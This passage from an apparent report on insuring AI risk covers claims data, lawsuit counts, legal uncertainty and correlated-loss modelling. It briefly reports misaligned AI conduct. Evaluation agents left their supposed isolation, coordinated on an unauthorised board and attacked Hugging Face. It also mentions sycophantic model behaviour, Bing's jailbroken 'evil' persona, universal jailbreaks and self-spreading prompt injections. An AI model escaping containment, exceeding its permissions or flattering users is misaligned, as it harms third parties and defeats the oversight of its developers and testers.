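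The comparison sorts insurers by their results, so luck alone would produce some gap. Each group also has only five insurers, and an insurer that charges more for the same customers will pay out a smaller share of its premiums. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which cyber losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. The insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with, like the American drivers who agreed to monitoring. Neither comparison connects a company's test score with its later claims.

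A direct study would not need a huge amount of data. Suppose an insurer covers two groups of agents, with one agent per policy. Each agent handles a million conversations a year, and the harmful error rate is 0.1% in one group and 0.2% in the other. If one error in 2,000 leads to a claim, the groups will average 0.5 and 1 claims per policy. With about 50 policies in each group, the insurer would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would have to record each agent's score before the policy began, count conversations as well as claims, and compare companies in similar businesses. A smaller difference between the groups, or fewer claims per error, would require more policies, which is a reason for insurers to pool their results.

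## What incidents, lawsuits and claims show about frequency and severity

Actuaries price established lines such as car insurance from records of how many claims occurred, how much exposure produced them, what each claim cost, and how that cost grew between the first report and the final payment. The public record for AI contains many counts but few of the other figures.

The recorded cost of a year's claims can keep growing after the year ends. Actuaries call this loss development, and it matters most in liability insurance because lawsuits can take years. Suppose claims on one year of an insurer's policies total $1 million at the end of that year. If first-year totals have usually been 20% of the final cost, the insurer expects to pay $5 million in all. A new line of insurance has no such history, so the insurer might assume 20% when the true share is 10%. The final cost would then be $10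 million, and the insurer may sell several more years of cover at too low a price before it finds out. Even a small claim can take more than a year to resolve. Air Canada's chatbot misled a passenger in November 2022, and a Canadian tribunal ruled on the case in February 2024.

### Insurers' own claims

Insurers' claims files should be the best evidence, but they are private and rarely identify AI losses. An insurer that pays for a chatbot's false statement under an older policy may record the claim as ordinary defamation. CSIS points out that insurers also cannot see which models their customers run or what they use them for. Without that exposure data, an insurer that labelled every AI claim still could not calculate how often AI use leads to a claim.

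*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that underwriters of lawyers' professional liability insurance are seeing AI claims and rising losses. This is an early sign of claims, but it is weaker evidence than a count of them because losses can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

Insurers could learn more by pooling their records. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database that would list each incident's system type, cause and estimated loss. American law allows insurers to pool claims data, but they have often kept it private to gain an advantage in pricing. Major cyber insurers did not form their data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Even a shared database would miss failures that nobody notices, such as an agent's plausible but wrong answers. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents,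 but much of that information will go only to regulators.

### What incident databases count

Public databases partly fill the gap. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects reports mainly from the news media. Its entry numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The case counts as an AI incident, but the system apparently worked as intended, so it provides no evidence about how often such systems fail.

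The number of incidents also depends heavily on the source. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC database, and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The total includes events that posed a credible risk of harm but caused none, and an insurer would usually not pay for those.

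*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American financial regulators. It warns that databases built from media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It has no data on costs, so when a company did not disclose a risk that later led to an incident, the researchers cannot tell whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company withheld the cost.

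Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI, assessed whether ordinary cybersecurity would have helped in 357 incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Hinton reports that she found no standard control that applied to 329 of them (92%), and only partial help in the other 28. These are one person's judgements, but they suggest that cyber insurers' claim frequencies are a poor guide to how often AI will lead to claims.

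Cyber records may be more useful for severity. Xu and colleagues matched 10,036 of 10,037 public cyber incidents to at least one type of loss in their pricing method for AI agents. The loss types are so broad that this match cannot show that the prices are right. They do not use the incidents to estimate how often agents cause claims, and they use publicly reported dollar amounts only to check that their assumed losses are realistic in size.

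### What lawsuit counts include

Lawsuits are closer to what liability insurers pay for, but the published counts disagree.

| Suits | Period | What the count includes | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Filed 2023–2025 | Frontier and generative AI cases in George Washington University's litigation database | Trout and colleagues |
| 249 | Up to 2026 | Generative AI cases in the Database of AI Litigation | RAND |
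| Over 700 | 2020–2025 | Suits related to generative AI in the United States | Gallagher Re |
| About 800 | 2025 alone | AI suits by American consumers | Trout and colleagues |

The first two counts appear to come from the same database. Trout and colleagues removed duplicates and searched the remaining 411 cases for terms such as "chatbot" and the names of models, which left 217 cases, including some from Canada and China. Plaintiffs filed 173 of those between 2023 and 2025.

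The third count comes from a report that Gallagher Re produced with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI liability cover. The report found that generative AI suits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). That is about 81% a year, but the 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT. None of the four counts includes a measure of exposure, so none is a frequency in the insurance sense.

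Incidents and lawsuits also tend to concern different harms. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. They found that 599 of 713 public generative AI incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes, while 150 of the 249 lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models.

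*Visible to the Court* (2026) finds a similar difference in subject matter between incidents and the written opinions of US federal courts. Intellectual property accounts for 28.79% of opinions, while the closest incident category accounts for 0.20% of incidents. System failures and limitations make up 26.42% of incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance make up 14.88% of incidents, compared with 4.69% of opinions on similar subjects. Opinions are an incomplete record of disputes because many cases settle before a judge writes one.

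The difference arises partly because the victim of a deepfake may not know who made it, or the culprit may have no money, while a publisher whose books a developer copied has a wealthy defendant and an established legal claim. An underwriter who priced liability cover from incident counts would therefore overestimate claims from deepfakes and miss most copyright claims. But deepfake incidents matter for a policy that covers stolen money, even if nobody sues.

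Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, observes that businesses that use AI but do not develop it barely appear in the 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. A retailer's insurer cannot learn much about chatbot claims from authors' suits against model developers. It also cannot conclude from the small number of cases that chatbots are safe, because customers may complain privately, accept a refund or never discover the error.

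The mix of AI lawsuits may be changing. In mid-2026, the consulting firm J.S. Held still found that copyright cases dominated (press release, *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge*, 2026). By October, the firm saw a shift away from disputes over how companies build their systems, according to *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* (Carolino, 2026). If the shift continues, lawsuits will become more relevant to pricing ordinary business policies, but older cases will become less useful for predicting new ones.

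### Incidents per unit of use

Road safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven, since a rise in deaths may only mean that people are driving more. Trout and colleagues tried to calculate something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models and the products built on them. They found that incidents grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350%. Growth of 350% means that usage becomes 4.5 times as large each year:

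Incidents after two years = 2 × 2 = 4 times the 2023 level

Usage after two years = 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 times the 2023 level

Incidents per unit of use = 4 ÷ 20.25 = 0.20 of the 2023 level

Over the two years, incidents grew by a factor of 3.77 and usage by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%, or 56% a year. An insurer that charged by use might be able to lower its rate, but one that charged each company a fixed premium could face nearly four times as many claims if its customers' usage grew at the same pace.

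The incident index is an average of four series, each measured relative to its own starting level:

- incidents involving frontier or generative AI in the AI Incident Database
- lawsuits involving frontier or generative AI
- OpenAI's reports of user complaints, content moderation and suspected child abuse material
- Anthropic's reports of banned accounts and suspected child abuse material

The usage index combines five measures: Gemini users, ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. Trout and colleagues count business spending twice because the other four measures mainly reflect consumers.

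The incident index is the weaker of the two because it mixes harms, accusations and successful prevention. When a company bans an abusive user, the index counts the ban as an incident, even though it may have prevented a claim. A company that improves its detection will also report more violations, even if its product is no more dangerous. Incidents grew to only 2.54 times their 2023 level when OpenAI's reports are excluded, and to 5.94 times when the AI Incident Database is excluded.

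Some data for the starting year are missing. OpenAI's reports under European law begin in 2024, and Anthropic has no 2023 figure for banned accounts. Trout and colleagues also left out OpenAI's one-time bulk removal of shared links to conversations, which accounted for more than 80% of OpenAI's own moderation actions in 2024. Including it would have made the 2024 figure more than five times as high.

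Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. When they left out one series, the ratio ended between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. These tests make it unlikely that one odd series produced the whole decline, but they cannot correct a bias that several series share.

Underreporting could be such a bias. Journalists may have covered a chatbot's invented answer in 2023 and ignored the same mistake in 2025. Underreporting would explain the whole decline only if the share of incidents that the index captures had fallen by a factor of about five, for example from 50% to 10%. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the extra reports prompted by public interest in AI.

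The usage figures have problems too. Newer reasoning models process far more text per question, and Google now runs AI on ordinary searches, so the amount of text processed can grow much faster than the number of tasks that could go wrong. Business spending rose 25-fold, but most of the counted incidents involved consumers.

The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so moderation and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement. The index is reasonable evidence that use grew faster than reported incidents, but an underwriter who cut the price per use by 80% because of it would be relying on three years of mostly consumer data. AIUC, which produced the analysis, also benefits if insurers see AI as insurable.

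### From an $812 refund to a $1.5 billion settlement

Reports of AI losses often list plaintiffs' demands, court awards, settlements and insurance payments side by side, although these amounts can differ enormously for the same event.

| Case | Amount | What the amount represents |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | 812 Canadian dollars | Tribunal award, including interest and fees |
| Wrongful-death suits against AI companies | Millions or tens of millions of US dollars each | Trout and colleagues' estimate of possible settlements |
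| Arup deepfake fraud | $25 million | Money lost to criminals |
| Wolf River Electric against Google | At least $110 million | Plaintiff's demand |
| Authors against Anthropic | $1.5 billion | Settlement |

Public accounts of these cases do not report any insurer payments. An underwriter can therefore use the table to imagine how large a claim might be, but not to calculate an average insured cost.

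The Wolf River case shows why a demand is a poor estimate of cost. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Google's AI wrongly stated that a state attorney general was suing the company. Suppose an insurer covered a similar $110 million claim, gave the plaintiff a 30% chance of winning, expected a winning plaintiff to receive 20% of the demand, and budgeted $3 million for the defence. Its expected cost would be:

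0.30 × 0.20 × $110 million + $3 million = $9.6 million

That is less than a tenth of the demand. If the chance of losing were 10%, the expected cost would be $5.2 million, more than half of it legal fees.

The wrongful-death figures are also estimates. Trout and colleagues expect large settlements because the defendants are rich and many of the people who died were young. Such cases can affect the price even if they are rare. Kenneally found that harmful outputs were a small share of her 357 incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones.

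Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books to obtain training data, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement amount is firm, but a retailer does not take on the same risk by using Anthropic's model in a chatbot. Its insurer should therefore not include this loss in the average cost of a chatbot claim.

Famous cases also distort the picture of typical severity. Companies may have lost a few hundred dollars on each of thousands of wrong refunds that never made the news. An underwriter needs those small losses to estimate the average loss, but would find them in customer-service records rather than court cases.

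### The 2026 state suits against OpenAI

Government lawsuits may also add to developers' costs. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

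California sued OpenAI on 16 November over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into the platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Ortutay's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) places the attack at the start of a series of alarming disclosures by AI companies.

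The California case shows a weakness in pricing by use. The agents were taking part in a test rather than serving customers, so the attack had little to do with how many people used ChatGPT or how many calls they made. An insurer of AI developers would also need to know how many agents each developer runs internally, what those agents can access, and how well the test environment contains them.

These suits are evidence of the legal claims developers may face, but they add no amounts to the loss record until courts rule or OpenAI settles. If a government wins, an insurer might pay much less than the developer, since liability policies often exclude fines and penalties. The insurer might still have to pay for the defence, and private plaintiffs could use facts that emerge in the state cases.

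### How unsettled law changes the cost

Courts have not yet decided many of the questions that determine who pays for AI failures. When an AI system causes a financial loss, its developers, data suppliers, integrators and users may all blame one another, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. Each party's insurer can face legal costs even if only one eventually pays damages.

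Many legal scholars think the opacity of AI systems will usually make it impractical to prove that a company was negligent or that its product was defective. Some therefore favour strict liability, under which a company that sells AI pays for the harm the AI causes without proof of fault. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that this argument overlooks how strict liability raises the cost of insurance. He concludes that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

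An underwriter has to set a price before the courts settle this question. In the earlier example of a customer-service agent, the expected loss was $25,000. Suppose a new ruling would triple the number of successful claims, and the underwriter thinks there is a 20% chance of such a ruling before the claims are resolved:

Expected loss = 0.80 × $25,000 + 0.20 × $75,000 = $35,000

The expected loss rises by 40%, although the agent makes as many errors as before. Testing the agent can't reduce this uncertainty. If the ruling comes, it will affect every similar policy at once, so the insurer can't average out the risk by selling more policies.

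The RAND study calls this danger a "legal shock", in which a ruling or enforcement action exposes many companies to liability for an already widespread practice. Trout and colleagues write that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

The law can also allow a wide range of damages for the same act. American copyright law generally allows $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 500,000 books, the total could be from $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic's settlement was near the bottom of that range, but an underwriter who had known the number of pirated books in advance would still have had little idea of the amount.

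### Rarer failures and larger losses

Trout and colleagues argue that AI failures are becoming rarer per use while the worst ones are becoming more costly. Both can happen at once because a company may give a more reliable agent more important work, where each mistake can do more damage.

The evidence for rising severity is mostly a sequence of examples, from a refund in 2022 to the Wolf River suit and wrongful-death cases in 2025 and 2026. As the number of incidents grows, the largest loss should grow too, even if the typical incident has not changed. If 1% of incidents cost more than $10 million, 100 incidents will produce one such loss on average and 377 will produce almost four, and the largest of four will usually exceed a single one. A better test would be whether the share of incidents above $10 million has risen, but the databases rarely record costs. The argument that agents now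 do more consequential work is currently stronger evidence of rising severity than the list of cases.

The table gives an invented example of how the two trends affect price. Each column describes a policy covering one million conversations. The risk loading is 2% of the standard deviation, and expenses and profit make up 30% of the premium.

| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims in an average year | 10 at $5,000 each | 2 at $5,000 each |
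| Chance and size of a severe claim | 0.1% chance of $5 million | 0.1% chance of $50 million |
| Expected loss without a limit | $55,000 | $60,000 |
| Standard deviation without a limit | $159,000 | $1.58 million |
| Premium without a limit | $83,100 | $130,900 |
| Premium with a limit of $5 million per claim | $83,100 | $25,900 |

Claims become about 80% less frequent, but the expected loss rises by 9% because the severe claim is ten times as large. The premium without a limit rises by 57%, mainly because the loading grows with the standard deviation.

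A fall in frequency can also outweigh a rise in severity, as it did for anaesthetists' malpractice insurance. Deaths during anaesthesia in the United States fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. According to Trout and colleagues, anaesthetists' premiums fell substantially even though the average payment per successful claim rose.

With a $5 million limit, the premium for the later agent is 69% lower than for the earlier one, because it reflects the fall in small claims but not the increase in the severe claim. Someone who looked only at the premium would conclude that the later agent was much safer, although its total expected loss is higher.

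## Correlated losses and scenarios for a whole portfolio

An insurer can estimate the expected loss on every policy correctly and still run out of money if one cause produces claims on thousands of policies at once. Insurers call this accumulation risk. An insurer can learn little about it from a policyholder's own tests, logs and claims, because it depends on how many other policyholders rely on the same things.

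### How one cause reaches many policies

The most obvious cause of correlated losses is a faulty change to a foundation model. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, but withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A similar change to a model that many financial advisers used could lead to claims against hundreds of firms with nothing else in common. Buying from different software vendors would not necessarily protect them. Insurance Business' *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* explains that products from different companies can make the same mistake if they share a foundation model.

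A model can also become unavailable without breaking down. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, gives an example. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it three days later under pressure from the US government, and brought it back on 1 July with new safeguards. Any business that already relied on it would have lost access in the meantime. A failure at one large cloud company could also stop agents built on many different models. Trout and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud services that agents run on.

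Shared tools create the same problem on a smaller scale. Security researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer records through any agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Other weaknesses affect the technology as a whole, such as "universal jailbreaks" that defeat the safeguards of many models, and prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to the next. Trout and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that such attacks had appeared only in research demonstrations and none had caused a major loss.

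A court ruling can produce claims against companies that share no technology, as in the "legal shock" that RAND describes. AI agents may also fail together because they react to one another. In early 2023, users persuaded Microsoft's Bing Chat to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. Bing then found those posts and used them as context, which made the persona easier to trigger. Trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes through similar feedback. Trout and colleagues consider it too early to estimate how often agents will fail this way or how much it will cost, and think no more than fifty people study the problem full-time.

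An insurer needs different information for each of these causes. For a faulty update, it has to know which model each policyholder uses. For a court ruling, it has to know what each policyholder uses AI for. For interacting agents, it has to know whose agents deal with each other.

### Provider concentration and its limits

Trout and colleagues report that three foundation model providers (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) account for over 80% of deployments, but it is unclear what this figure measures. They elsewhere call it a share of the market, and it may be a share of spending, since they cite the same source for the growth of business spending on AI. They also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on these three providers. Even if the figure is right, an insurer would need to know how much of its own cover depends on each provider, which could be very different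 from the market average.

They give several reasons why a failure at one provider might do less damage than the concentration suggests. Each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. Most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Developers also fix flaws quickly and rebuild much of the technology every few months, so claims from a hidden defect have less time to build up than claims from a toxic chemical that people are exposed to for decades.

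Backups help most with outages. They let a company keep working when its usual model is down, but they can't undo wrong advice the model has already given. They also need spare capacity. If a provider with 40% of all traffic failed, the others would have to handle 67% more traffic than usual. Trout and colleagues note that foundation model providers have not yet shown that they are as reliable as the large cloud companies.

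Models from different providers may also share weaknesses. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can be correlated even when companies use different providers. One possible reason is that developers who compete for high scores on the same benchmarks may make their models more alike (Insurance Business, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

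Fast updates shorten the time an old flaw stays in use, but they can also deliver a new flaw to every customer within hours.

### What a shared failure does to the total

Xu and colleagues use a common-shock formula to show how one event can affect every policy:

Loss on a policy = (1 − Z) × loss in an ordinary year + Z × loss in a shared-failure year

Z is 1 if the shared failure happens and 0 if it does not. Chance also affects each policy separately, but Z is the same for all of them.

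Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in an ordinary year. It expects 100 claims costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million. Now add a 1% chance of a shared failure that brings claims on 20% of the policies. This could happen if half the policyholders used the same model and 40% of those had a claim. The total in such a year would be about $2 billion:

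Expected total = 0.99 × $100 million + 0.01 × $2,000 million = $119 million

The standard deviation rises far more, because total losses in the two kinds of year differ by $1.9 billion:

Standard deviation ≈ √(0.01 × 0.99) × $1,900 million = $189 million

The 1-in-200-year loss, which regulators typically use to set capital requirements, is about $126 million when claims are independent and about $2 billion with the shared failure. The shared failure happens once in 100 years, so it accounts for all of the worst 0.5% of years.

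The table adds the cost of capital, on the assumption that the insurer holds capital equal to the 1-in-200-year loss minus the expected total and pays 10 cents a year for each dollar of it.

| | Independent claims | With a 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $100 million | $119 million |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $189 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $126 million | About $2 billion |
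| Expected loss per policy | $10,000 | $11,900 |
| Cost of capital per policy | $260 | $18,800 |
| Expected loss plus capital | $10,260 | $30,700 |

The shared failure raises the expected loss by 19% but triples the price before expenses. Most of the price increase pays for the possibility that the AI systems all fail together, so a tripled price does not mean that the systems have become three times as dangerous.

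Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem. With independent claims, the standard deviation per policy falls from $995 for 10,000 policies to about $100 for a million. Xu and colleagues show that with a common shock, the variance of the average loss approaches a fixed minimum as the number of policies grows:

q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shared-failure year − average loss in an ordinary year)²

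Here q is the chance of the shared failure. In the example, the average loss per policy is $200,000 if that failure happens and $10,000 if it doesn't, so the standard deviation per policy cannot fall below about $18,900.

Spreading policies across providers helps if the providers fail independently. Suppose the policyholders divide evenly among three models, each with its own 1% chance of a failure that brings claims from 20% of its users. The insurer would face failures about three times as often, each about a third as large, so the expected total would still be $119 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss would fall from $2 billion to about $760 million. If a weakness shared by all three models had a 1% chance of producing claims from 20% of all policyholders, the 1-in-200-year loss would return to about $2 billion.

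The capital requirement is also very sensitive to the chance of a shared failure. If that chance were one in 250 instead of one in 100, shared failures would occur in fewer than 0.5% of years, and the 1-in-200-year loss would drop to about $132 million. Nobody could tell from a few years of data which chance is correct. The average loss over the worst 0.5% of years is steadier and would fall only from about $2.0 billion to $1.6 billion.

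### Adding up silent AI exposure

An insurer can make a similar calculation for its silent AI exposure. It first lists the policies that might have to pay. Laux and colleagues offer a grid of six families of AI events and 11 types of policy, where the insurer marks each combination as covered, excluded or unclear according to its own policy wording. The list should go well beyond technology policies. Scenarios from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) include an AI failure at an airport that leads to travel insurance claims, and an error in an AI-controlled water system that makes people ill and leads to accident and health claims.

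The insurer then finds out which models and vendors its policyholders depend on. Software can scan a company from outside and detect that it uses Claude, for example, but Laux and colleagues point out that such a scan can't easily show what the company uses Claude for. The insurer can ask in a questionnaire, but the answers may be incomplete and soon go out of date.

Next the insurer chooses a specific event. Suppose a faulty update makes a popular model give wrong answers for three days, and the agents that rely on it give clients bad advice and disrupt their owners' systems. For each type of policy, the insurer estimates how many policyholders use the model in a relevant way, how many of those would claim, and how much it would pay after the deductible and limit. It then removes policies with an AI exclusion. The figures in this table are invented.

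| Type of policy | Policies | Use the model in a relevant way | Of those, make a claim | Average payment per claim | Policies without an AI exclusion | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and omissions | 4,000 | 30% | 5% | $500,000 | 90% | $27 million |
| Cyber | 6,000 | 40% | 10% | $100,000 | 100% | $24 million |
| General liability | 20,000 | 20% | 1% | $250,000 | 50% | $5 million |
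| Directors and officers | 1,000 | 30% | 1% | $2 million | 100% | $6 million |
| Total | 31,000 | | | | | $62 million |

If the event has a 2% chance of happening in a year, it adds $1.24 million to the insurer's expected annual losses, or $40 per policy. The insurer could easily overlook $40 when setting each premium, but it would have to pay the whole $62 million at once if the event happened.

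The total can be badly wrong because the uncertain inputs are multiplied together. If the share of policyholders using the model and the share of those users making claims both doubled, the loss would rise from $62 million to $248 million. If courts refused to apply the exclusions, it would rise only to $70 million, so in this example the insurer has more to gain from learning how its customers use AI than from tightening its policy wording. The insurer also has to avoid counting a loss twice when a customer could claim it under two policies, and to subtract what its reinsurers would pay.

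Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a single claim. Suppose a retailer's agent wrongly charges 1,000 customers $2,000 each, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible. If each error is a separate claim, none exceeds the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If all the errors count as one claim because they have the same cause, the insurer owes $1.95 million, subject to the policy's limit. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers consider stating in the policy what makes several losses count as one.

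The result is hard to check because the claims record is incomplete. Allianz Commercial believes that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, directors and officers, and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*).

### Published scenarios and their figures

Trout and colleagues want risk modelling firms, universities and regulators to develop AI catastrophe scenarios with loss estimates, as the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee has also urged. They want each scenario to define the event, explain how losses spread, and estimate the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. It should also show how much capital the loss would use up and at what point reinsurance would start to pay. In July 2026 they said this work still needed to begin.

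Laux and colleagues classify AI events but don't estimate the losses they would cause across an insurer's portfolio. The Lloyd's Market Association developed 65 scenarios across ten classes of insurance and asked underwriters to assume that the policy covered the loss and estimate how large it might be, as a percentage of typical policy limits. For a business interrupted by an AI malfunction, over a third expected a loss of about 15% of the limit, while a quarter thought it might reach the full limit. For bad professional advice produced by AI, 58% thought the loss might reach the full limit.

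These answers are opinions about the loss on one policy, and no scenario received more than 19 responses. The survey did not estimate how many policies one malfunction would affect. If a malfunction affected 1,000 policies with $1 million limits, a 15% loss on each would cost insurers $150 million and a full loss on each would cost $1 billion.

Trout and colleagues describe a much larger disaster, with about $100 billion in direct damage. They suggest it could reduce US economic output by several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors lost confidence. Most of that loss would come from these reactions, and insurers would pay for little of it.

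Lloyd's of London has published a more detailed scenario for a cyberattack that does not depend on AI. It estimates the global economic loss at $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in North America. Lloyd's models three levels of severity, with annual chances of about one in 30, one in 200 and one in 1,000. An insurer could use the same structure for an AI scenario, but it couldn't use the $3.5 trillion as an estimate of claims, because the figure includes losses that no policy covers.

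The most important missing input is how strongly AI losses move together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which treats AI subscriptions with usage caps as a form of insurance, finds no loss history to estimate this from. It concludes that modellers can only use comparable events, such as cloud outages, attacks on widely used software and past model updates that worsened performance.

### The CrowdStrike outage

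The best-known comparable event occurred in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed millions of Windows computers. No attacker was involved. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems at the same time because they had the same supplier.

Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake* puts the insured loss between several hundred million dollars and $1.5 billion. Parametrix, a company that models and insures outages, estimated at the time that the economic loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft was $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion.

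Many of the affected companies had no suitable cover, and those that did often had low limits for failures at a supplier. Cyber policies usually pay for lost income only after a waiting period of several hours. Suppose a supplier's failure causes a company to lose $100,000 an hour for 20 hours, and its policy has a ten-hour waiting period and a $500,000 limit for supplier failures. The company loses $2 million, of which $1 million falls after the waiting period, and the insurer pays $500,000. If the failure lasted nine hours, the company would lose $900,000 and receive nothing.

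The gap affects how underwriters should read other reports of large losses. Insurance Business cites industry estimates that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 cost $5 billion to $15 billion. If insurers paid the same 10% to 20%, they would pay $0.5 billion to $3 billion, but that percentage depends on which companies the outage affected and how long it lasted.

An outage at an AI provider could follow the same pattern, but a model that gives wrong answers could be worse for insurers. Liability policies generally have no waiting period, and the policyholder may not discover the harm until months later. According to Actuarial Review, the researcher Tom Johansmeyer argues that damage from cyber events is reversible, which limits the size of the loss. Jess Fung of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter responds that some AI mishaps cause irreparable harm. For example, a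 company can't reverse an injury caused by wrong medical advice.

Silent cover can also raise the insured share of a loss. Insurance Business puts the insurance industry's losses from NotPetya at more than $3 billion, at least twice its highest estimate for CrowdStrike. It attributes most of the NotPetya losses to policies that did not mention cyberattacks. An insurer that assumes AI losses will fall mainly on its cyber policies could overlook similar losses on its other policies.

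### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Misuse can produce correlated claims without any single failure. Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that AI is increasing the speed and scale of attacks and that businesses are reporting more incidents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen roughly eightfold.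 Many are thought to involve AI, but the reports don't show how many.

These attacks are correlated because the same tools became available to many criminals at about the same time. Suppose 10,000 cyber policies each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim, and better attack tools raise that chance to 3%. The expected total rises from $100 million to $300 million, which is 20 standard deviations above what the insurer expected when it set its premiums. The insurer can raise prices at renewal, but if annual policies renew evenly through the year, the average policy still has six months to run at the old price.

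The insurer's reinsurance may not help either. Some reinsurance contracts pay when the losses from one event exceed a set amount, but attacks by unconnected criminals may count as thousands of separate events. The insurer would need a contract that pays when its total losses for the year exceed a set amount.

A company can be the victim of an AI-assisted attack without using AI itself, so mapping which policyholders use which models would not have revealed this exposure. The company's security matters more than its use of AI. Laux and colleagues describe a criminal who used AI to break into more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker exploited weak passwords on devices that did not require a second form of identification. The National Cyber Security Centre found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the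 attacks it had seen. An insurer can therefore reduce this kind of correlation by requiring basic precautions, although these would not prevent a faulty model update.

Most cyber policies do not mention AI, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The firm expects disputes over how terms such as "malicious act" apply when a system attacks without direct human involvement. Insurers will probably pay for many AI-assisted attacks as ordinary cyber claims. If so, the losses will affect the price of cyber insurance even if insurers pay nothing under AI policies.

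### Whether insurers can cover a shared model

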